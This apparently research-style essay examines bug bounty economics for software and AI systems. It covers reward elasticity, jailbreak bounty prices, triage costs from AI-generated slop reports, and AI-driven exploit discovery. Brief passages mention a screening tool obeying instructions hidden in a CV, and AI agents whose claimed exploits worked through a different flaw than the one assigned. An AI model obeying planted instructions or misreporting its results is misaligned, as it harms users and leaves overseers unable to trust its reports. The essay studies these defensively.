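In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty program, which covers services such as YouTube. The top reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important products barely changed. Google had not changed its rewards substantially since 2013, and its main competitors seem to have kept theirs the same for the rest of 2024. Comparing the months before and after the increase is therefore a fairly clean test of its effects.

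*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's private records, which the researchers could access because most of them work there. Between January 2023 and December 2024, 487 testers reported 957 distinct flaws to the main bounty. The researchers compared it with two other Google bounties whose published rewards didn't change, where 199 testers reported 367 flaws.

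Reports to the main bounty rose 37%, from 35.4 a month to 48.3, while reports to the comparison programmes rose 11%. A simple before-and-after test suggests that the main bounty's rise wasn't chance. But if the rewards caused it, reports should have jumped or started climbing faster around July 2024, and the evidence for either is weak, since random variation would produce results that strong about one time in ten. Flaws can take months to find, which would make any jump less sharp.

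The rise in valuable reports is much clearer. Judging from the monthly averages, testers reported about six flaws in Google's most sensitive services in the 18 months before rewards increased, and 20 in the six months after. Google's reviewers marked 27 reports as exceptionally good in the first period and 34 in the second, which was only a third as long.

Supply elasticity is the percentage change in valid reports divided by the percentage change in rewards. Wang and colleagues used the average reward Google paid, which rose by 177% across all flaws.

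| Kind of flaw | Extra reports per month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Top tier (most sensitive services) | About 3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | 4.2 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| High or critical severity | 5.6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |

An elasticity of 0.21 means that doubling the average reward would bring in about 21% more reports. The top-tier elasticity is large, but its interval is very wide because it depends on a handful of reports from before the increase. Even the low end of that interval is a strong response. The high-merit elasticity might be below 1, which would mean reports grew more slowly than rewards. Severity describes the attack and tier describes the target, so testers may have moved to more important targets without finding many more severe attacks.

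The average payment is an imperfect measure of price because it also rises when testers submit more valuable flaws. In the comparison programmes, it rose by 76% even though the published rewards stayed the same. Some of the 177% rise in the main bounty probably has the same cause, so testers' response to price may be somewhat larger than 0.21.

Google's monthly payments rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, or roughly $11,500 for each additional flaw reported. Much of the increase went to people who would have reported something anyway. For the top tier, each additional flaw cost about $17,600, barely above the average top-tier reward of $16,600, because Google had received so few of these reports before the increase. A builder can therefore offer large rewards for rare, serious flaws without spending much on reports it would have received at the old price.

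### Who responded to the money

Some of the gain came from testers already in the programme. They found more top-tier and high-merit flaws than in the previous half-year, though fewer flaws in total. Meanwhile, the share of reports about Google's ordinary applications fell by about half, so the new rewards seem to have redirected effort.

Newcomers accounted for much of the rise in the total. The number of people joining each month didn't increase noticeably, and most newcomers never found a valid flaw, but a small group was very productive. Wang and colleagues suspect that Google attracted these people from elsewhere. That would help Google's users but could hurt users of whatever those testers had been examining before. The study couldn't measure any such harm.

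The increase in total reports is also less certain because Google gave its cloud products a separate bounty in October 2024, and the publicity may have drawn in testers. When Wang and colleagues removed cloud flaws from the data, the total no longer rose, although top-tier and high-merit reports still did. Both kinds of report tapered off later in 2025, perhaps because testers had already found the easier flaws. The study supports the premise about payment, but it doesn't establish whether outsiders found flaws that Google's own engineers would have missed.

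An earlier study seems to show that money matters less. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed more than 50,000 valid reports that companies received through HackerOne between August 2014 and January 2020. They estimated that the elasticity of reports with respect to the bounty was only 0.1 to 0.2. In their main estimate, doubling the bounty brings in about half an extra report a month, and the median programme gets four a month. They concluded that most testers care more about experience, reputation or doing good than about money.

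Both studies can be right. Google's elasticity for all flaws is also about 0.2, and the large responses appear only when Wang and colleagues separate out the valuable reports. Sridhar and Ng said their estimate was probably too low because they had no measure of severity. HackerOne's programme managers told them that newcomers hardly respond to price, while the best testers, who have many other offers, respond more. The bounties also differed greatly in size. The median in the HackerOne data was $367, and doubling that is unlikely to persuade an expert to spend three months on a difficult problem.

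Some companies now offer rewards aimed at these experts. GitHub (2026), which hosts software code, has made its invitation-only programme permanent and pays members at least $30,000 for a critical flaw. Google has added a $250,000 reward for demonstrating full administrative control of its cloud systems, according to Arghire's *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (2026).

### What AI flaws earn

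AI builders' maximum rewards vary more than twentyfold. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rewards for universal jailbreaks, and Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, gives the maximum for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. The figures for Mozilla's 0DIN come from a directory entry, CybersecTools' *0DIN AI Bug Bounty*.

| Programme | Highest reward | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Security Bug Bounty | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | An exceptional security flaw |
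| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak for biology |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | $35,000 | A universal jailbreak for biology |
| 0DIN | $15,000 | Severe flaws, such as running code remotely or chaining jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | $7,500 | Hijacked agents and similar failures |

Google's total payouts are more informative than a maximum reward. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* (2026) reports that the AI bounty Google opened in October 2025 had paid $350,000, and that Google's AI-related payments totaled $890,000. One AI event produced 70 valid reports for $400,000, an average of about $5,700 per report.

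Hardly anyone will earn OpenAI's $172,000 reward. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, the calculation starts with $100,000, adds 30% because the flaw is in a recent feature and 15% for a high-quality report, then applies the bonus for the top loyalty level. That last bonus is apparently another 15%, since the total is $171,925. A newcomer who wrote an equally good report about an older feature would get $115,000. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI presents the $172,000 as an illustration, not as a payment it has made.

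The increase is still large. In another of OpenAI's illustrations, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. Before the change, a team at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. The loyalty bonus should help OpenAI keep good testers, although Google's experience suggests that attracting a few excellent newcomers can matter just as much.

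### What testers earn

Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge in February 2025 paid $55,000, all of it to four winners. Split evenly among the 339 people who got past at least one question, the money would have come to $162 each, or about $15 an hour. The earlier private test of Anthropic's prototype paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour.

A fixed reward also becomes less attractive as the system gets harder to break. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, Anthropic's $35,000 reward works out to an average of $35 an hour. If better safeguards halve that rate, the average falls to $17.50, and the builder has to double the reward to keep testers' average pay the same. OpenAI doubled its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026.

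The average also doesn't show the risk. Someone who can spare 200 hours has an 18% chance of finding a jailbreak at the higher rate, and just under 10% at the lower one. These odds suit people with another income, people who enjoy the puzzle, and firms that can spread the risk over many attempts, but not a skilled freelancer with rent to pay, who may be just as capable of breaking the model. A builder that receives few reports can't tell whether testers tried and failed or never tried.

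Partial awards reduce this risk. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, and OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success. But both companies grant these awards at their own discretion, so testers can't count on them. Making partial awards easier to earn would also give testers a reason to stop early, as the rules for Anthropic's prototype did.

Ordinary bounties offer a better chance of a modest income. Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It* describes an older HackerOne survey of nearly 1,700 testers in which about 12% made $20,000 a year and about 3% made $100,000 or more. Yet 14% got nearly all their income from bounties, and another 25% got at least half. Many of them must have lived on fairly little, which is easier where salaries are low. At the better-paid end, Google paid 747 people a total of $17.1 million in 2025, an average of about $22,900. That gives testers an obvious financial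 reason to choose Google's bounty over a jailbreak contest.

### Is the supply of testers shrinking?

Matt Fredrikson of Gray Swan thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the best models. The top performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Attacking an agent now involves configuring test environments and planting content where the agent will find it.

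Gray Swan's online chat group grew to about 15,000 members, by the company's own count, and hasn't shrunk since. Fredrikson told Kahn that the community would have shrunk if the company hadn't worked hard to keep people interested. Membership is a poor measure of skill, because someone can stay in the group for years without attacking anything.

HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* (2025) gives more encouraging figures. Of the testers surveyed, 41% were already testing AI systems and 58% had learned new skills in AI security. However, testing an AI system could mean looking for ordinary bugs in the website around a chatbot, and the survey didn't measure whether these people could break a frontier model. Many people might be entering the field, but very few of them might be able to do the hardest work.

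Builders can also train testers. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. The new Arena offers beginners' challenges and certificates, and its best performers can get invitations to paid testing work. Training could increase the supply of testers, which a bigger prize for existing experts can't do.

### What competes with a bounty

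Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounties, but for a much narrower set of flaws. A tester who finds a minor website bug probably has no other buyer, but one who finds a flaw that takes over a phone may have several. To hear about that flaw, the builder has to compete with those buyers or rely on the tester's conscience.

There is little direct evidence that testers sell flaws to criminals instead of collecting bounties. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in their general category, and retailers about 1.4 fewer. The result for financial companies would fit a theory from Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, that people who find flaws in banks have a more tempting alternative to reporting them because stolen bank accounts are easier to turn into money than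 stolen social media logins. But banks may also be harder to break into, and Sridhar and Ng treat the estimates as statistically uncertain.

Outbidding attackers might not be the best response even where they do compete for flaws. HackerOne worked with economics and policy researchers from MIT and Harvard to model the market for flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* reports that price alone doesn't control this market, and that paying for better tools and techniques for finding flaws is a more efficient way to deplete attackers' stockpiles. HackerOne makes its money from bounties, so its conclusion that they have limits deserves some weight.

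Other testers stay silent because they fear legal liability. In a survey that Sridhar and Ng cite, nearly a quarter of 1,698 leading HackerOne testers had withheld a flaw because they had this fear and the company had no published policy. A larger reward wouldn't have helped much in those cases, but safe harbour might have.

Testers also work for publicity and jobs. Finding a flaw in a well-known product can impress employers, and Sridhar and Ng report that companies attract far more interest from testers once they start publishing the flaws found through HackerOne. But for most companies in their data, fame made little difference. A company at the 75th percentile for Twitter followers received only about 0.09 more reports a month than one at the 25th.

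The private jailbreak programmes require non-disclosure agreements, which prevent participants from getting much of the public recognition their findings could bring. A contest with a public leaderboard may be worth more than a larger cash reward to someone hoping to build a career.

### Could someone sell a jailbreak?

The highest published reward for a universal jailbreak is $50,000, a thirtieth of Google's top reward for a phone exploit. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026) reports that Google offers up to $1.5 million for taking over a Pixel phone without any action by its owner and keeping that access. Without lasting access, the same attack earns up to $750,000.

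Some of that difference reflects what a buyer would get. A phone exploit gives the buyer access to someone else's phone, perhaps a government minister's. A jailbreak gets answers out of a model, and the buyer may be able to get the same answers from a different model with weaker safeguards. If the model runs on the builder's servers, every use also gives the builder a chance to notice the jailbreak and block it for everyone, so a buyer has little reason to pay a million dollars for something that could soon stop working.

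A modest legal resale market already exists. 0DIN pays $500 for simple ways around a model's refusals and $2,500 for attacks that work across models. It turns accepted reports into tests and detection tools, which it offers to companies that want to protect their own AI systems. No criminal broker's price for a jailbreak has turned up. Such sales would normally be private, so this is only weak evidence that nobody sells jailbreaks, but it leaves the comparison with phone exploits unsupported.

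The best argument for paying a high price for a jailbreak involves hacking. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), from the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, argues that jailbreaks matter more now because a successful one can give an attacker a frontier model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. If a jailbroken model found one flaw worth $100,000 before the builder noticed, the jailbreak could be worth nearly that much to a criminal, about three times the most Anthropic pays for a biological jailbreak.

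Agent hijacks may have a natural market too, because, like phone exploits, they give the attacker a victim's messages or money. OpenAI's safety bounty pays at most $7,500 for such flaws, and an attacker might make more from a single victim with a large bank balance. Builders probably face little competition for most jailbreaks, but assuming the same about hijacks would be risky.

### Price as a measure of security

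The computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by the price at which someone offers to sell a way to break it. Suppose a builder publicly offers $10,000 for a universal jailbreak and adds $10,000 every month until someone claims the reward. If nobody claims it at $90,000 but someone does at $100,000, the lowest price acceptable to any capable tester who knew of the offer was between those amounts. Customers could then compare that price with the price for a competitor's model or for the next version of the same model.

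The lowest price at which someone will sell a flaw may be well below what most people would charge to find it. Anthropic's February 2025 challenge produced a universal jailbreak for a $20,000 prize, which suggests a low price for that version of the system. But the entrants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total, which would have cost $185,000 at $50 an hour, so most of them were in effect donating their time. An attacker who had to hire people in secret might pay much more than $20,000, while one with a skilled friend willing to help might pay nothing.

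A cap limits what anyone can learn from an unclaimed reward. If nobody claims Anthropic's $35,000, a jailbreak might cost $40,000 or $4 million, and nobody can tell which from the offer. Anthropic's discretion over payment makes the measure weaker still. A tester who expects an even chance of full payment, and nothing otherwise, will value the offer at $17,500, so the absence of a seller is evidence about that price rather than $35,000.

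Published prices also change for reasons unrelated to a product's security. Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, reports that Google reduced its Chrome rewards in May 2026, then in October quadrupled the base reward for one common class of flaw to $2,000. Google had said in May that it wanted to direct rewards towards flaws that AI tools struggle to find, so its prices partly reflect what it wants testers to work on.

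Secrecy is the biggest problem, because outsiders can't interpret a reward without knowing whether anyone has earned it. When OpenAI doubled its biology reward, it didn't say whether anyone had earned the old $25,000. If nobody had, the safeguards might have become too hard to break for that amount, but if ten people had, OpenAI might have been paying more to find out how bad the problem was.

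## The cost of checking reports

Besides paying a reward for a flaw, a company has to pay staff to check every report, and most reports don't describe a new flaw. The third premise of the argument for a market is that builders can afford the checking.

Bounties pay only for success, which used to discourage careless reports because writing a report took time. Suppose a flaw earns $2,000 and a report takes $100 worth of the tester's time. Reporting is then profitable only if the chance of a reward is above 5%. If a language model writes the report for ten cents, reporting is profitable at any chance above one in 20,000. The company's cost of checking each report hasn't fallen as much, because someone still has to investigate a report to find out that it is worthless.

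If checking a report costs *c* and a share *v* of reports are valid, each real flaw costs the company its reward plus *c* ÷ *v*. Figures published by Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, allow a rough estimate. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four members of curl's security team for between half an hour and three hours apiece. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl.

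Suppose three people each spend an hour checking a report. When 15% of reports were valid, as in curl's earlier years, finding each real flaw took 20 hours of checking. In 2025, when 5% were valid, it took 60 hours. At $50 an hour, that is $3,000, more than twice curl's average reward of about $1,150.

### Programmes close or narrow

False reports were a minor nuisance in the early years of curl's bug bounty. By early 2024 the program had received 415 reports and confirmed 64, and Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* described the rubbish ones as quick to spot and discard. By July 2025 about a fifth of submissions were what he called AI slop, which could take a long time to disprove.

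He tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. A form asked testers to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked better, but not well enough, and the bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

The reward can't fully explain the surge in reports to curl. Other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node.js and Rails, had received about as many reports as before or slightly fewer, according to HackerOne's figures for the preceding year.

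The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that pooled donations to reward people who found flaws in open-source software such as curl, stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026. It paid only after a project had confirmed and fixed the flaw, so the projects did the checking. A project received 20% of each award and nothing for checking a false report. Its share of a $1,000 award was $200, enough to pay for four hours' work at $50 an hour.

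Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* blamed the Internet Bug Bounty's pause on an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports. The program's own notice gives a different reason: AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than projects could fix them. The pause also ended rewards at Node.js, which hadn't chosen to end them, according to the project's *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

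GitHub kept its bounty but made it stricter. In May 2026 it began requiring a working demonstration of real harm and asked testers to check the output of any AI tool before submitting it. Reports that lead to a small improvement without showing a significant risk now earn merchandise. In July GitHub split the programme in two.

| Severity | Public reward | Reward for invited testers |
|---|---|---|
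| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Testers qualify for the better rates with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. This rewards accuracy, but it also gives some testers a reason to delay reporting flaws. Someone who has found two critical flaws would earn $20,000 by reporting both at once. They could earn at least $40,000 by reporting one, joining the invited group and then reporting the other, but the second flaw would stay unfixed in the meantime.

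In March 2026, CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that Google's open-source bounty would require stronger evidence for some reports. This evidently wasn't enough, because on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software, which includes the Go programming language. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) quotes the company as blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google still accepts reports about the software's supply chain and has promised an update in early 2027.

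The file-sharing company Nextcloud has also suspended payments because of illegitimate AI-generated reports, according to heise's *Due to AI*. Intel suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, but Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* notes that Intel hasn't confirmed AI reports as the reason.

### Better reports, and more of them

Curl received fewer reports just after it stopped paying rewards. In March 2026 it returned to HackerOne, still without paying, and reports were soon arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. They were also much better. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of reports that were confirmed at 15% to 16%, at least as high as before the flood. In May, *The pressure*, also by Stenberg, counted more than one report a day. By the autumn he considered the slop "practically gone", although every recent report had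 involved AI.

Better AI models are a more likely cause of the improvement than dropping the reward. When Stenberg informally asked other projects, people from Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and many others reported the same trend.

Curl receives twice as many reports as before, and the share that are valid has tripled, so it learns of six times as many real flaws. If each report still takes as long to check, curl spends a third as much time per real flaw, which supports the premise, but total checking time has doubled and the same few people have to do it. Stenberg wrote in May that he might soon have to cut his hours. A rich AI company can hire more staff, so curl's difficulty is weaker evidence about what OpenAI or Google could afford.

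Google's complaint in October and Stenberg's account may describe similar reports, though they seem to contradict each other. When 15% of curl's reports were real security flaws, many of the others described ordinary bugs, which made up about 43% of reports earlier this year. A bounty program that pays only for security flaws could reasonably count those bug reports as invalid.

Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The team has been raising its standard for minor vulnerabilities, which somewhat lowered the number it confirmed. For a project that wants to fix bugs, 41 useful findings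 out of 45 is excellent, but a bounty would have paid for only five.

Valid reports can also be duplicates. Testers who point similar models at the same code tend to find the same flaws, and etn.se's *New problem* reports that maintainers of curl and the load balancer HAProxy have received reports of the same flaw several days in a row. If ten people report one flaw, the company pays one reward but has to read ten reports, each perhaps hundreds of lines long. Requiring a working demonstration doesn't reduce this burden, because all ten reports can meet the requirement.

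Duplicate reports do give some information about how easy a flaw is to find. If ten testers found it in a week, attackers can probably find it too, so it should be fixed sooner. But the nine testers who weren't first earn nothing and may not bother next time.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to use its public issue tracker to report low- and medium-severity flaws. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help with the assessments and fixes. Public reporting should also reduce duplicates, because testers can see what others have reported. Attackers can see the reports too, and Stenberg accepts that they will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws.

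### Who bears each remedy

Most remedies make reporting more burdensome, including for honest testers. Many of the examples below come from a survey of platform rules by Oyama and colleagues.

| Remedy | Example | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration | GitHub requires one with every report | All testers, most of all when proving the flaw would mean attacking someone |
| Deposit | Cantina keeps the money if a report is spam | Testers with little money or no ordinary bank account |
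| Cap on newcomers | Immunefi allows one report a day until the first paid one | New testers, including skilled ones |
| Reputation threshold | Node.js blocks newcomers who have no track record on HackerOne | New testers |
| Identity check | Testers prove who they are before reporting | Testers who want anonymity or live in excluded countries |
| Automated triage | HackerOne offers AI-assisted triage free to open-source projects | Whoever pays for it, and testers whose genuine reports it rejects |
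| Quality bonus | OpenAI pays extra for well-written reports | The company |

Working demonstrations have become easier to produce. Stenberg says making one used to be a hard part of the job and is now "just a prompt or two". Requiring one therefore deters fewer people than it once did, but a working demonstration still saves the checker time. Google now tells testers that the best reports contain little besides the demonstration. The requirement works badly for some flaws. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and received no reward, because the people checking its reports wanted proof that it could have obtained only by using the keys in an attack.

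The time needed to write a report used to discourage weak ones, and a deposit restores some of that deterrent. With a $2,000 reward and a $50 deposit that the platform keeps after a failed report, a tester gains on average only if the chance of success is above 2.4%. A tester who is 90% sure loses an average of $5 in deposits per report. Cantina also refunds deposits on rejected reports made in good faith, so careful testers should lose even less. Stenberg rejected deposits for curl because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would put off some people with real findings.

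Limits on newcomers take little work to run, but they restrict the group that accounted for much of the rise in reports when Google raised its rewards in 2024. GitHub allows testers up to four reports before they have a track record. Node.js allows none, so first-time testers have to build a reputation elsewhere or find another way to report. Quality bonuses avoid restricting newcomers but do nothing to deter mass submissions.

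### When honest testers leave

Platform rules burden testers but mostly not attackers, who don't need to submit reports. Oyama and colleagues examine when a builder is still better off with such rules. They take the race model, in which testers and attackers compete to find severe flaws first, and add two costs. Each expert tester has a participation cost, *f*, which could be a deposit or the time it takes to build a demonstration. The builder has a triage cost, *β*, for each unit of searching by testers, on the assumption that more searching produces more reports.

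The builder posts its reward first. Expert testers then join until the next one would expect to gain less than *f* from searching. When a platform raises *f*, testers leave until there are so few rivals that taking part is worthwhile again. Each one who remains searches harder, with effort

*α* = √(2*f* ÷ *c*)

where *c* now stands for how costly effort is to testers. In the base case *c* is 2 and a rule change raises *f* from 0.128 to 0.175, so each remaining tester's effort rises by 17%. But the number of expert testers falls from 25.8 to 8.8, and their total effort falls by 60%, from 9.25 units to 3.68.

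With weaker competition, attackers' combined chance of reaching a given severe flaw first rises from about 58% to 81%. Attacks then cost the builder 3.57 units more and rewards cost it 2.39 units less, for a net loss of 1.18 units if triage is free. If triage isn't free, the builder also saves *β* for each of the 5.57 units of searching that no longer happen.

Change in the builder's cost = 1.18 − 5.57*β*

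The two effects cancel when *β* is about 0.21. Above that value the rules leave the builder better off, and below it the builder is worse off despite spending less on rewards and triage. The units are arbitrary, so 0.21 can't be converted into a dollar amount per report. As a rough guide, at that value triage makes up about 13% of the builder's total costs from attacks, rewards and triage before the rule change.

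Builders with more to lose from an exploited flaw have more reason to be wary of such rules. In the base case, an exploited flaw costs the builder 30 units. When triage is free, the builder loses 0.51 units from the rule change if an exploited flaw costs 10, and 11.01 units if it costs 100. At a cost of 100, the posted reward is too small to keep any expert tester in the programme after the change.

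A platform might not notice that the builder is becoming less safe, because success rates and average earnings per tester improve. Each remaining tester's chance of winning a race rises from 1.69% to 2.30%.

Oyama and colleagues used illustrative numbers, chosen to match earlier examples rather than taken from any company's records. They found a break-even point in all 14 sets of numbers they tried, but it ranged from about 0.12 to 1.92. A more serious limitation is that the model contains no low-quality reports. Platforms have the rules to block those reports, so the model includes the rules' main drawback but leaves out their main benefit. The model is a useful warning about a side effect, but it can't show that the rules are a mistake.

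The result also assumes that the builder leaves its reward unchanged. If the builder sets a new reward after the rule change, the participation cost never increases its profit in the base case, because cutting the reward would have reduced the number of testers more cheaply. curl's experience counts against relying on reward cuts, since it cut its reward to zero and was soon receiving more reports than ever. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that the flood of reports followed the spread of AI tools rather than any change in rewards.

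They also offer a test that a builder can apply to its own records. A rule has certainly helped if its savings on triage and rewards exceed the drop in valid severe reports times the damage from one exploited flaw. Suppose a rule saves $300,000 a year and valid severe reports fall by two. If an exploited flaw costs the builder $100,000, the rule has helped even if attackers exploit both unreported flaws. If it costs $1 million, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might exploit neither.

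A filter that rejected only worthless reports would reduce the builder's checking costs without driving testers away. Automated triage comes closest to this, but it has to be accurate. If a tester expects the filter to reject one in five good reports, their expected reward falls by a fifth, and they may leave as they might if the platform raised its deposit.

### Checking a report about a model

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary software, where running a demonstration once often shows whether a bug is real. For a model, the checker may need many runs. OpenAI's threshold for agent hijacks is a 50% success rate. Suppose the builder accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a hijack that just meets the threshold and a 20% chance of accepting one that works 40% of the time. The checker then needs about 150 runs to tell the two apart. A script can do these runs cheaply once someone has rebuilt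 the tester's set-up, with the same model version, tools and planted content.

Dangerous answers are more expensive to check because someone has to judge whether they would help to make a weapon. The private test of Anthropic's prototype classifiers produced 113 reports on ten questions, which could contain as many as 1,130 answers. If an expert paid $100 an hour spent 20 minutes on each, grading would take about 377 hours and cost nearly $38,000, on top of the $95,000 Anthropic paid in rewards. The builder also can't post the answers publicly and ask volunteers to help, the way curl now does with its minor flaws.

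Language models can do most of the grading for much less money, but testers can exploit the marking scheme, as some did in that test. A builder probably still needs experts to grade the reports that would earn the largest rewards, and there are few enough of these reports that it can afford to.

Another way to reduce checking is to declare a type of report ineligible. GitHub generally treats prompt injection as the user's responsibility if the user chose to give the content to an AI tool. By that reasoning, the recruiter whose screening tool followed instructions hidden in a CV is responsible for trusting the CV. The rule means GitHub's staff have many fewer reports to check, but it leaves the recruiter unprotected.

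AI builders usually run their models on their own servers, so if they keep logs, they can look up a tester's conversation and see what the model answered. This gives them an advantage over curl's maintainers, who may need hours to disprove a convincing crash that a language model invented. Inventing a jailbreak is much harder if the builder can compare the report with its own records.

No figures were found for what AI builders spend on checking reports, but evidence from contests suggests that checking can cost very little when the organiser sets the targets in advance. In Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, an AI judge ruled on about 1.8 million attempts, and experts handled only the appeals. The third premise therefore seems fairly likely to hold for contests and for jailbreak programmes with fixed questions. It is less likely to hold for open-ended bounties, which are also the most likely to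 find a kind of failure that the builder hadn't thought to test for.

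## Automated discovery and the pace of fixing

The fourth premise of the argument for a market is that builders fix reported flaws before attackers use them, and that the fixes reduce total harm. This premise has become harder to believe in 2026 because AI systems now find software flaws much faster than people fix them.

### What a flaw costs to find

As recently as 2025, AI was bad at finding flaws. *BountyBench*, a benchmark that a Stanford-led team published that year, tested AI agents on 40 flaws from 25 real software systems. Companies had paid testers between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. The agents had to find a flaw without a description of it, exploit a flaw that the researchers had described, or repair one. The highest success rates by any agent were 12.5% for finding flaws, 67.5% for exploiting them and 90% for repairing them. The flaws found were worth $3,720 in rewards, and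 the flaws repaired were worth up to $14,422.

Flaws have since become much easier to find. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used its Claude models to find 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. That rate includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers won't fix, so a bounty program would have paid for fewer. Companies in Project Glasswing have also searched their own code. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, the internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious.

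OpenAI has published the clearest figures on cost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how the company ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026. One group of AI agents picked out the 7% of the code that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach. Another group listed 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. More agents then reproduced 1,724 of these on isolated machines and built working exploits for 948 distinct flaws. Each exploit gives an ordinary user full control of the computer. The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, or $1,279 per exploit.

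A similar run in July had produced 166 exploits for $513,690, according to *OpenAI*, an article on the Colombian technology site ENTER.CO. That is about $3,100 each, so the cost per exploit fell by nearly 60% in three months.

Hacking contests have paid between $20,000 and $70,000 for exploits of this kind, and Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* reports that the 948 exploits would be worth $18.9 million to $66.3 million at those prices. No contest would pay those prices for all 948, and the API bill leaves out the staff who reviewed every exploit and patch. Their review was needed because, of the 200 successful exploits the agents claimed in an early run, reviewers found that 20 had worked through a different flaw from the one assigned. Even so, an attacker with the same model could search for flaws at far less than a skilled person used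 to charge.

Attackers are already using AI to search for flaws. HotHardware reports that Google has confirmed the first case of attackers using an AI-developed exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google also found that monthly flaw disclosures more than doubled between January and August 2026, from 5,045 to 10,740. The number of flaws that attackers exploit has risen similarly, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

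### Testers and their tools

There isn't much sign yet that cheap automated searching is putting human testers out of work. In an article for Infosecurity Magazine, HackerOne says testers earned more than $47 million through its platform in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier. HackerOne is an interested party, and its total includes earnings by testers who let an AI tool do most of the searching, so the total doesn't measure how much of the work people still do themselves. HackerOne also says easy findings now pay less, which fits with automation taking over the simpler end of the market.

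AI has made some testers faster without replacing them. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), an exploit writer describes preparing a Linux attack for a hacking contest. AI helped find the bug, demonstrate it and make the attack more reliable, but it reasoned poorly in places, and the writer still had to use judgement in the final tuning.

OpenAI is moving some outsiders to harder problems. On 2 November 2026 it announced a plan to use its own models to look for weaknesses in its infrastructure, with help from outside security firms. One of them, Hacktron, had previously worked in OpenAI's security bounty, which in effect served as a trial for this work. Its chief executive, Zayne Zhang, writes in *Partnering with OpenAI* that its researchers will concentrate on OpenAI's connections with third-party services. Flaws in these connections may not be visible in either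 company's code alone. A second firm, Cathedral Systems, will help to find weaknesses and check that the fixes work, but Centrum.cz reports in *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026) that OpenAI has published no results from that work.

Hacktron also gets wider access to OpenAI's strongest security models, which most testers can't use. SiliconANGLE reports that the restricted Cyber version of GPT-5.6 completed 95% of a set of advanced security requests, while the public version completed 1.5%. The GPT-5.6 version in Daybreak Blue, the broader tier for approved defenders, completed 2%, so approval at that level made almost no difference. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November to a small group of vetted customers. Anthropic lets businesses see what its Mythos 5 model finds in their code without letting them use the model directly, according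 to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

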